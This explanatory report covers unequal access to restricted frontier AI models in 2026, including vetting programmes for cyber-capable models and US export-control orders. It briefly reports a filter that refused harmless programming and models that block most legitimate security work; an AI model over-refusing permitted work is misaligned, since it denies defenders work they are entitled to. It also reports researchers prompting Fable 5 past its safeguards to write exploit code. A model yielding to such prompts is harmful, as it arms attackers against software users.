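# Unequal Access to Frontier AI and Unequal Protection from Its Risks

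## What is the complaint about access to frontier AI?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that one system can write software, answer medical questions and translate contracts without being trained specifically for any of them. American companies make the strongest models. The United States and China hold a large share of the chips, money and top researchers needed to build more of them, according to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank.

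For some years, a customer with a credit card in most countries could rent roughly the best model on the market. That changed in April 2026, when Anthropic, a developer in San Francisco, gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a selected group of organisations under a defensive programme called Project Glasswing. In the company's own tests, the model had been unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and the company judged general sale too risky. In a restricted release like this one, a developer offers a model only to users that it or a government has approved.

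Critics complain that the approved users are mostly rich, American or allied with America, while much of the world gets principles, toolkits and summits on AI safety. They speak mainly for the Global South, a loose term for the varied lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific. At the 2026 UN General Assembly, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). That count includes all concerns about AI, so it measures interest rather than agreement with this complaint. At a special summit on AI safety held by Barbados and the UN in Bridgetown in November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that protections were fragmented and that governments were too often "playing catch-up", as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges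 Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reported. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said every country should have the chance to build, test and use AI on its own terms, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

### Levels of access

People who argue about access often have different things in mind. It helps to keep five levels apart, from the narrowest to the widest.

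1. Internal use: only the developer's own staff run the model. Mythos Preview was at this level until April 2026.
2. Vetted access: an outside user gets permission after checks on identity, purpose and security. In September 2026 Claude Mythos 5.1 was open only to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a similar system for its models with strong hacking skills, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted.
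3. Paid service: the model runs on the company's computers, and any customer the company serves can send in text and get text back for a fee. Claude Fable 5.1, which was on general sale while Mythos 5.1 was not, cost $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million of output. (A token is a word or a piece of one.) A job that read a million tokens and wrote a hundred thousand would therefore cost $15.
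4. Free service: the company carries the computing bill and limits what the user gets, usually by capping the number of requests or substituting a smaller model.
5. Downloadable weights: the weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and whoever has a copy can run the model on their own machines. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify.

Once someone has downloaded a model's weights, nobody can take them back. *No longer a fable, not a myth either* (2026), from the Nigerian outlet News Times, explains that the holder does not depend on the provider's computers and can strip out the safety layers or retrain the system. A customer of a hosted service has no copy of the weights and can lose access. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not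 quickly work out which customers the order covered, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* still carries notices of the interruption and the later return of service.

A customer can also have access to a model but not to all of its capabilities. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared an underlying design, but Anthropic gave Fable 5 extra safeguards (training, filters and monitoring that aim to stop a model from causing or assisting harm). These safeguards sent sensitive requests about hacking or biology to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. So a bank could pay for Fable 5 and use it for its accounts, but still not get Mythos-level help looking for security flaws in its own systems.

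The complaint is also about timing. Fable 5 went on general sale about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so most of what Mythos Preview could do was out of reach only briefly. In *Cut Off*, a May 2026 essay, Anton Leicht expects staged access to become normal. US security agencies would see a new model first, followed by trusted defenders, most of them American firms, and then companies that pass strict identity checks. Everyone else would get the model months later, many of them only through limited products such as chatbots. By the time they could use it freely, its successor would already be going through the same stages.

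How much unequal access matters depends on what the newest model can do that earlier ones cannot. Winter-Levy and co-authors call the gap between the best systems and open or cheap alternatives the "frontier premium". If the premium is small, the complaint about access has little force, no matter who gets the newest model. If it is large, a few months' wait could leave one country's banks vulnerable to attacks that banks elsewhere can already block.

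### Protection and guidance

Safety protection is anything that lowers a person's actual risk from AI, such as working safeguards, patched software, enforceable law or independent testing. Safety guidance means principles, toolkits, training and advice on AI risk that don't give people access to models or enforceable rights.

A software patch is a clear example of protection. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Begins Project Glasswing to Hunt Software Flaws With AI*. If a browser company fixes one of those flaws and releases an update, a shopkeeper in Accra whose phone installs it is safer, even if they have never heard of Anthropic.

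One example of guidance is the Readiness Assessment Methodology of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. Governments use it to review whether their laws, institutions and skills are adequate for governing AI. The review gives a government a description of its gaps, but it doesn't provide a model, a patch or a right to either.

People can therefore be protected without having access, which is easy to forget when discussion focuses on who got Mythos. Guidance can also help. An assessment might lead a health ministry to put somebody in charge of updating hospital computers, which would make patients safer. The critics object to guidance that never leads to this kind of action.

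### The argument in four premises

1. Access to the strongest models follows wealth and alliance.
2. People without access still bear the risks.
3. What they get instead is mostly guidance.
4. Such a division needs a justification, and nobody has given it one.

The argument concludes that the division is unjust until someone justifies it. If premise 2 is false, frontier AI looks like any other expensive product that rich people get first. People without access are getting a real benefit in return for the risk if premise 3 is false.

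The first list of Mythos users seems to support premise 1 strongly, but Singapore's experience and the June order seem to count against it. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes 12 partners, mainly US technology companies and banks, plus more than 40 unnamed organisations and the US government. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June the G7, a group of large, rich democracies, discussed "trusted partner" access to American models. Yet Singapore is one of the world's richest countries and a close security partner of the United States, and on 5 May 2026 a minister told its parliament that the government had no direct access to Mythos, according to ORF Middle East. The June order also affected allies, less than two weeks after Anthropic had extended Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries.

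So money and friendship with Washington were not enough. Being an American company with widely used software seems to have helped more, which suggests that Anthropic instead picked the organisations able to fix the most. A fair test would compare two similar operators, such as two electricity grids or the makers of two equally popular pieces of software, with one in a rich allied country and the other not. The premise stands if the second operator waits longer or is refused more often, and falls if both fare the same. Outsiders cannot make this comparison for recipients whose names they do not know. China's offer of free AI to developing countries, which Stan also covers, weakens the premise only to the extent that the free models are nearly as good as the best ones.

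Premise 2 relies on the fact that the same browsers and operating systems run in Lagos and in London, so a flaw that an attacker can use in one city can usually be used in the other. Leicht predicted on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that countries without their own frontier models will by default take on all of the risk and very little of the benefit. Confirming this would require records of AI-assisted attacks in countries without access, with the losses measured against the size of each economy, and figures on how long hospitals and banks there take to install a patch. The premise would be weaker if attackers kept mostly to rich victims, or if patches arrived everywhere at once. A blog post, *Will AI resilience protect developing nations?*, suggests that some regions may have so few people with technical skills that there would be almost no misuse there, even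 though their infrastructure would be easy to break. That would offer little protection, since an attacker can work from another country.

To test premise 3, one would list everything that outsiders offered a given country in a year and sort it into protection and guidance. The number of people reached and the amount of risk removed would be better measures than the number of programmes, because one automatic update can do more good than a hundred workshops, but they are much harder to determine. Some offers will also be hard to classify. According to Xinhua, participants at Bridgetown proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies give countries a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of graphics processors, the chips that run AI. Working pools would be much more than guidance, but in November 2026 they were still a proposal. The premise would be false if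 poorer countries were getting free testing, security repairs or model access on a large scale.

Premise 4 is partly moral. Anthropic has given reasons for limiting access, so the premise has to mean that the reasons do not justify the division as it stands. For talks about AI rules, *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, sets out reasons that officials in rich countries may have for talking among themselves: a small and similar group agrees faster, and only the few countries that make the cutting-edge technology need to coordinate. The danger of a hacking tool explains why Anthropic did not sell it to everybody, but not why a bank in New York may have it and a central bank in Southeast Asia may not. Publishing criteria that are the same for every applicant, and giving reasons for each refusal, would do much to refute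 the premise. Unexplained decisions support it, and the June order is one, at least in public. According to News Times, Anthropic said that the government gave it no detailed written justification.

### Who makes the argument

The complaint is older than restricted release. In November 2023, Gruver-Barr and LaForge objected in *Minding the AI Power Gap* that most discussion of AI's effects and regulation took place in nations with 1.3 billion people, while the 6.7 billion in low- and middle-income countries got little attention. They wanted those countries to take part in the discussion. They also wanted openness, arguing that AI is software, not a weapon of mass destruction, and that outsiders can inspect open code for faults. The case for openness now needs to be made again, because they were writing before any model could do what Mythos Preview does. *Voice and Access in AI*, a GovAI white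 paper, sensibly treats having a say in the rules and being able to use the technology as separate goods, since a country can get either without the other.

Tuhu Nugraha, who heads an Indonesian network on economics and regulation, took up the complaint in *Claude Mythos and the Global South's AI Governance Dilemma*, published in Modern Diplomacy within weeks of the Mythos announcement. His essay describes two inequalities. The first is in preparedness. Only a few actors have early warning, access for testing and the skill to evaluate models, so everyone else prepares later and with less information. The second is in representation. Many countries are users of frontier AI or markets for it, with no real part in deciding what counts as harm or where the thresholds lie. Nugraha's proposals are fairly modest: limited testing partnerships, shared intelligence, stress tests in sectors such as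 finance, energy and telecommunications, and a "Digital Non-Aligned Movement" through which Southern states would bargain together. He does not ask Anthropic to publish the model. He also does not cite an attack that earlier access would have prevented, so the essay supports premise 1 more than premise 2.

Nugraha draws the line between countries, but restricted release also shuts out individuals, whose complaint is about class as much as nationality. An independent programmer in Ohio lives in the most favoured country but may have no better chance of vetted access than one in Nairobi. A large bank in Lagos might have a better chance than either. Governments could add fifty countries to the list of trusted partners without resolving this complaint.

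Access is not the main subject for Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, which came out sixteen months before Mythos. They ask what AI that matches or beats people at economically valuable work would do to countries with weak institutions, recurring wars and economies that live by cheap labour. They see six dangers:

- a harsher economy, as firms in rich countries automate work they used to send abroad;
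- deadlier armed conflict;
- more repressive and longer-lasting authoritarian rule;
- manipulation on a new scale, in places where trust in technology is high;
- deeper subordination of local cultures to Western ones;
- mass death from systems that pursue goals their makers never intended.

Abungu and colleagues doubt that a country can do much about this alone, because users can get round a national block with a virtual private network and the data centres may be abroad. They recommend expert study groups, national policies aimed at the most capable systems, and coalitions that press Western governments and AI companies while development is still under way. *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) had already discussed the Global South's part in governing catastrophic AI risk. The later paper makes the fullest case for premise 2, though much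 of it is forecast. It only partly supports wider access, because two of its six dangers, war and repression, could get worse as more armed groups and governments obtain strong AI. The paper describes foreign suppliers and smugglers as likely routes.

Leicht's version of the complaint includes rich countries. His divide between "frontier haves and have-nots" runs through Europe and America's Asian allies, and it comes from scarcity as much as from anyone's choice. Another copy of an office program costs its maker almost nothing, but every extra user of a frontier model takes up scarce chips. Leicht expects Washington to favour American buyers and to use access as leverage in unrelated disputes. If he is right, goodwill at the AI companies will not close the gap. Other writers have focused on the older question of who decides. Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar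 AI Race*, objects that the rest of the world has little say in how the technology is built, tested and governed. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, objects that American developers now police themselves while governments of the Global South look on.

### The main reply

Restriction may protect the people it excludes. When Anthropic announced the Mythos programme, it argued that such capabilities would soon spread, perhaps to people with no commitment to using them safely. It said defenders therefore needed the capability before attackers had it, so that they could repair the infrastructure that, in the words of Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page, "billions of people depend on". If the repairs reach everyone, a clinic in Malawi benefits from work at Microsoft without having access itself. General release would have given attackers the same tool on the first day,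 and poorer countries might have suffered most. *Will AI resilience protect developing nations?* argues that these countries have the least capacity to adapt, and that a power grid brought down by an attack stays down longer where there are few electrical engineers. Anthropic also presented the restriction as temporary. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, it said it was working towards general access, once it had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. These are strong reasons not to release everything to everyone at once, which neither Nugraha nor Abungu and colleagues propose. They are weaker reasons to refuse vetted access to a competent security team in Jakarta, provided the team can keep the model secure. The case for restriction also depends on the repairs reaching places like the clinic in Malawi.

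## How do AI companies choose who may use a restricted model?

Anthropic chose the first users of Claude Mythos Preview because of the software they maintain. When it announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, it named twelve organisations, including itself. Nine of the others sell technology or computer security: Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Cisco, Broadcom, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. The other two are the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports freely available software. All twelve have their headquarters in the United States. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them. American companies made up most of this first group of about 50, according to the Financial Times' *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries*. Until June,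 the group's only known member outside the United States was the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models.

Anthropic promised these users up to $100 million in usage credits. Once the credits ran out, they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, so the job that costs $15 on Fable 5.1 would cost $37.50.

Anthropic did not plan to put Mythos Preview on general sale. It meant to try new filters on a weaker model before selling later models of Mythos Preview's strength. In its announcement, Anthropic also gave a national reason, writing that the US and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI and that it had been discussing the model's uses in attack and defence with American officials. So whether a country was a US ally was part of the company's thinking from the first day, although Anthropic did not list this as a condition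 of access.

### The June expansion

Organisations lobbied for access over the next two months, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Banks, regulators and governments outside the US asked for the model, or at least a briefing on what it had found. In late May, EU officials went to San Francisco to discuss joining. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

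Anthropic did not publish the list of countries (Business Today, 2026). The Financial Times got 14 names from one person familiar with the matter: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* (Durán) repeats the list and adds the United Kingdom. The United States, where new members such as the login company Okta are based, brings the total to 16, so the list may be complete or nearly so.

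No country in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, the Middle East or Southeast Asia is on the list, and India is the only country on it that is not rich. This list is better evidence than the April one for the critics' first premise, that access follows wealth and alliance, because by June Anthropic was deliberately looking abroad. But it comes from one unnamed person, and the outlets that repeat it do not confirm it.

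What the known members do helps explain why some were chosen. Two Belgium-based organizations joined in June: Swift, which carries payment messages between banks around the world, and Euroclear, which settles trades in shares and bonds. South Korea's members included Samsung and SK Hynix, whose memory chips are widely used in phones and servers. In India, Business Today cited a Bloomberg report that the outsourcing firms Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services would get access, along with CERT-In, the government's team for responding to cyberattacks. NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also joined, but their selection looks more political.

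Anthropic said that most of the new members supply critical infrastructure to many countries besides their own. It intended to extend its geographical reach "much further", but gave no date or list of regions. It estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools. The 200 organisations were well under one per cent of that number.

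### What the criteria reward

In June, Anthropic said that a successful attack on any new member's code could be catastrophic. It estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet security requirements before getting the model.

Only about sixteen countries have at least 100 million inhabitants. An attack that cut off electricity to every home in Ghana would affect about 35 million people, so Ghana's grid operator would fall far short of the 100 million threshold even though the whole country depends on it. A company with a single office can meet the threshold if it writes one component of a popular phone. The criterion counts people per piece of software, and the software with the most users comes mostly from large firms in rich countries, so the criterion can exclude Ghana even if nobody at Anthropic wanted to.

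There is a good argument for counting that way. Each additional user is another place from which the model could leak, and Anthropic could supervise only a limited number early on. Fixing a web browser protects its users everywhere, including in Ghana, while fixing one utility's control software protects only that utility's customers. The drawback is that software written for a single small country gets the lowest priority, however badly its people need it.

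The threshold does not explain every choice. New Zealand has a member but only about five million people. That member may be a company with customers abroad, or one of the minority that Anthropic did not estimate to meet the 100 million threshold, but New Zealand also belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance with the US, Britain, Canada and Australia. Brazil and Indonesia each have more than 200 million people, so an attack on either country's main payment system could plausibly pass the threshold, yet neither country is on the Financial Times' list. Importance to the world's software explains most of the known names, and alliances seem to explain some of the rest.

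### One model under two names

On 9 June Anthropic replaced all-or-nothing access to the model with two tiers. It put Fable 5 on general sale and offered Glasswing members an upgrade to Mythos 5, which shared the underlying model but had fewer safeguards. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, told Axios that the company was deliberately conservative at launch and that the filters would also block some legitimate security work.

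The split narrows the complaint considerably, because a hospital in Lima can buy Fable for its ordinary work without being vetted. Security work is the exception. Anthropic says in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that its generally available models, including Fable 5.1, "block most cyber work". They do so because finding a flaw to fix it takes the same skill as finding one to exploit it, so filters often cannot distinguish defenders from attackers by the request alone, and Anthropic vets the customer instead.

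Access also depended on where the customer was. Days after the launch, the US government's order stopped access to both new models. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early testers, including Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, kept the older Mythos Preview, while ENISA lost its access. At the end of June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 organisations, all American, according to the German broadcaster DW. A post on a Korean developers' forum, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), says that the next version, Mythos 5.1, remained open only to some verified American organisations until October. If that is right, the foreign members who joined in June spent the summer without the newest model.

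In August Anthropic offered some of Mythos 5's security capabilities through partner companies' products and set aside $35 million in credits for open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). The partners' customers benefit from the model without having to pass Anthropic's checks.

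### Three tiers

On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with an older scheme that had loosened the filters on its weaker models for approved security teams. The merged Cyber Verification Program has three tiers, which all include Mythos 5.1, and later Mythos 5.2, with looser filters at higher tiers. The table follows the current rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. In the table, penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points.

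| Tier | Work allowed | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking whether reported flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Penetration testing and writing attack code | Organisations only | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
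| Specialized Access | Penetration testing of critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks | Organisations only | Up to 25 | None |

In April, the independent programmer in Nairobi had no obvious way to get access. Now the programmer can apply for the lowest tier with a paid account, a passport or other photo ID, a description of the work and perhaps a selfie. There is no 100-million test. Anthropic says the lowest tier is enough for most operators of critical infrastructure, so Ghana's grid operator could apply too. Approval loosens only the security filters, and the biology filters stay in place at every tier.

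The second tier is harder for small organisations. Every applicant must confirm that it uses phishing-resistant logins and devices under its own control, limits outgoing network traffic and runs background checks on staff. A company with its own testing team must also prove that it has a security programme, for example with a recognised certificate or a scheme that has been paying outsiders to report flaws for at least a year. Anthropic has made a path for smaller testing firms that lack the usual accreditations. These firms need a business registration at least a year old, public information about their services, two testers with professional certificates, and a recent report or client reference with the confidential parts removed. A five-person firm in Dakar could do all of this, but it would take a far larger share of its time than it would of a large bank's, and the bank probably has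 most of the paperwork on file already.

Each of these demands has a sensible purpose. An attacker who steals an approved tester's login also gets the loosened model, so one user's weak security puts others at risk. Anthropic also keeps participants' data by default to look for misuse, except for some organisations that already had an exemption. That could be the hardest condition for a central bank or a ministry to accept, because it means leaving details of its unrepaired weaknesses with a foreign company.

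Anthropic and the US government jointly vet each member of the top tier, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). Existing Glasswing members move into this tier without a new review for current models. A newcomer must show that it has authority to test such systems and explain what it cannot do in the tier below. The choices Anthropic made in April and June, under criteria that favoured large firms, therefore still determine who has the loosest access now.

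Approved security companies can pass some of the benefit on to their clients. With separate permission, their staff may use the model on a client's systems, as long as the client never uses the model directly and receives only finished work that the staff have checked. One approved firm in Lagos or Lima could serve dozens of clinics and town councils that would never pass vetting. This may matter more for poorer countries than how many of their organisations are on Anthropic's list, but there are no public figures on how many firms have this permission or where they are.

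### OpenAI's programme

OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026 with automated identity checks, and the company later added higher tiers for people willing to prove that they work in cyber defence, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Individuals verify themselves, and companies apply for a whole team. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* describes plans for thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, at a time when Anthropic was working with dozens of organisations.

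Users in the higher tiers could request GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an OpenAI model that refuses fewer security requests. For instance, it can take apart a finished program to look for malware without the original code. OpenAI was more cautious with this model, and SecurityBrief US reported that the first users would be vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. OpenAI also gave it to the American and British government testing bodies. By June, OpenAI also had a version of the stronger GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails. The Financial Times described GPT-5.5 as similar to Mythos in capability and said OpenAI had given it to a larger group of trusted partners.

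An identity check is a fairer first requirement than a count of people affected, because a tester in Nairobi can pass it as easily as one in New York, provided the system accepts Kenyan documents. It is also easier for a dishonest applicant to pass. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access*, its application page for vetted companies and security practitioners, that it does not expect its checks to prevent all misuse and relies on them together with its other safeguards. Since October, the two companies' systems have looked similar, with a light check for ordinary defensive work and stricter checks for anything close to attack.

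Both companies also have a commercial interest in selective access. As Axios pointed out, it lets them earn money from models they consider too dangerous to sell openly, at a time when both were considering going public. Anthropic filed for its share offering the day before it announced the June expansion. The safety reasons could still be valid, but the companies also profit from the users they choose and have more than one reason to want large customers.

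### Models that stay inside

Only Anthropic could use Mythos Preview until it gave the first partners access. While only the developer can use a model, a bank in New York has no more access than one in Jakarta, and the inequality is between the developer and everyone else.

A developer can still use a model it does not share to do work for outsiders. When it launched its Cyber Mission on 8 October, Anthropic (2026) offered open-source projects free, regular security scans by its strongest models, and the volunteers who run these projects do not have to qualify for Mythos. Other help has been limited by country. StateScoop described an Anthropic programme of credits and training that is only for American state, local, tribal and territorial governments. The programme uses publicly available models, so Anthropic could have offered the same help to a city government in Peru without the worries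 about Mythos.

### Who was refused?

Outsiders know far more about acceptances than refusals. The launch partners are public, but Anthropic declined to name the organisations it added in June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Accepted companies sometimes announce it themselves because it is good advertising. *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that ArmorCode, a security firm, announced its acceptance in August. Rejected companies have no such reason to announce the outcome. Anthropic's programme pages give no count of applications or refusals, by country or by tier.

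Anthropic has explained in general terms why it might refuse an applicant. In October its help page, also titled *Cyber Verification Program*, listed factors including the kind of work an organisation does, whether Anthropic can confirm its identity, whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers, and which tier it wants. Another factor covered the applicant's legal and regulatory environment, the risk that somebody diverts the capability to another use, and the risk that somebody compels the organisation to hand over its access. A skilled and honest team could fail on that last point because of its government. The worry is reasonable, but most governments can compel companies to do things, and Anthropic did not say how it measures the risk or which countries it considers too risky. A later version of the page omits the list and says refused applicants may try again after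 seven days, preferably with stronger evidence.

Some people cannot even apply, because the company does not serve their country. *The Quiet Competence of Being “Late” to the AI Party* (Mbaya, 2026) reports that until September 2026, anyone in the Democratic Republic of the Congo who opened Claude, Anthropic's ordinary chatbot, found a notice that it was unavailable in their region. Many used a virtual private network to get around the block. The country's digital ministry then announced that Claude was available, after what it called official outreach to Anthropic. Neither the ministry nor Anthropic explained what had changed.

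A country's absence from the known lists could therefore mean that Anthropic refused its organisations, that none of them applied, that nobody invited them, or that they have access but have not said so publicly. The Singaporean minister said that the government had no direct access to Mythos, but that does not show whether it had asked for access.

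## How do governments limit foreign access to AI models?

A government can cut off an organisation's access to a model even if the organisation has passed the company's checks. The United States has the most power to do this because American companies make the strongest models. It has mainly used export controls, which require a company to get a licence before giving certain goods, software or know-how to foreigners. Lawmakers wrote these controls for physical shipments and copied files, but using a model over the internet involves neither. When a customer in Nairobi uses a model hosted in Virginia, the weights stay in Virginia and the customer receives only text.

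The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 restricted exports of advanced AI chips and some model weights, but not the use of models over the internet. It sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy chips fairly freely, countries under arms embargoes such as China and Russia could get almost none, and all others faced caps. Switzerland and Singapore were in the middle tier with India and Kenya, so the tiers followed alliances more than wealth. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would drop the rule. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, a law firm note, reports that the administration promised a replacement without saying what form it would take. Thirteen months after the announcement, the Commerce Department restricted two models for all foreign countries.

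### The order of 12 June

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent the company a letter restricting foreign access to both models. He required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It did not apply to Anthropic's older models.

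Nationality matters because of a legal idea called the deemed export. If a company in California shows controlled technology to a French engineer at its office, the law treats this as sending the technology to France, since the engineer could take the knowledge home. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the order covered organisations incorporated abroad and everyone who was not a US citizen or lawful resident. A Nigerian with a green card, for example, could still have lawfully used Fable 5 that weekend.

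In practice neither could, because Anthropic had switched the models off for everyone. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. An email address and a card number do not show a customer's nationality, and a New York bank may have hundreds of foreign employees sharing one company account.

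The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor. In its own tests, weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had a lot of money at stake in that finding, but anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison, and the government has not published a rebuttal. The administration complained that Anthropic had not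 responded seriously when Amazon raised the problem, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

### Is a chatbot's answer an export?

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence. The Commerce Department has often sent such letters to chip companies about particular buyers in China. A letter covering every foreigner was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. One of the rules Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users in listed countries, which is a strange basis for keeping Fable 5 from civilians in countries such as Canada.

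It is also doubtful that Anthropic was exporting anything. A deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code, and Fable customers never see the model's weights or code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was also considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give the Commerce Department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have it.

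The government could answer that access gradually gives the technology away. In distillation, a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this. But Harvard Law Review points out that the deemed-export rules exempt ordinary finished software, even though programmers can sometimes work out the source code from it, slowly and imperfectly. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has raised a narrower theory that an individual answer might count as controlled technology if somebody needs the information in it to develop a controlled item. This could justify blocking certain answers, but it is much harder to apply to a whole model that people also use for accounting and translation.

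An American customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. The department withdrew the controls a week later, which removed most of the customer's reason to continue the suit, but the department has not given up its claim that it can impose such controls again.

### How access came back

Approved American organisations were the first to regain access to Mythos 5, and they did so before the general public got Fable 5, although Fable 5 had stronger safeguards.

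| Date in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Paying customers worldwide | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | US organisations approved by the government |
| 1 July | Paying customers worldwide | US organisations approved by the government |

The letter of 26 June named the approved organisations in an annex. It also let their foreign employees use Mythos 5, so an Indian engineer at an approved American power company could use the model again, but India's own cyberattack response team could not. Axios reported that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".

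On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models. According to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026), Anthropic had promised in return to look for and report security risks, and to work with the government on how it releases current and future models. The department could restore the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The filter also refused harmless programming requests more often, so Fable was slightly less useful when customers everywhere regained access.

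Foreign access to Mythos 5 no longer required a licence, but most foreign users still did not get it. Anthropic said it was coordinating with the government on when to readmit its international partners. From July onwards, the limit on foreign access therefore depended on an understanding between the company and officials, which is harder to challenge in court than a letter citing a statute.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

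OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 publicly on 26 June. At the US government's request, it began with a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called this "bad news" for users. OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The limit lasted about twelve days, until the government approved a broad release on 8 July. Most Americans had to wait too, so the limit did not target foreigners in particular.

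Both episodes came just after an executive order of 2 June, in which President Trump told the security agencies to set up a voluntary system for reviewing new models. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington research group, the agencies are meant to write a secret test of hacking ability and ask developers to give the government any model that reaches the test's threshold, for up to 30 days before its first release outside the company. The agencies are also meant to work with industry to choose "trusted partners" who may use the model early.

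The White House finished the details of its AI testing framework in early August, briefed the companies it had invited and kept the document private. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that during the review a developer would have to limit its own employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log every user. It was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in November that a nonprofit, the Protect Democracy Project, had sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government in September, but that officials then declined to produce key ones.

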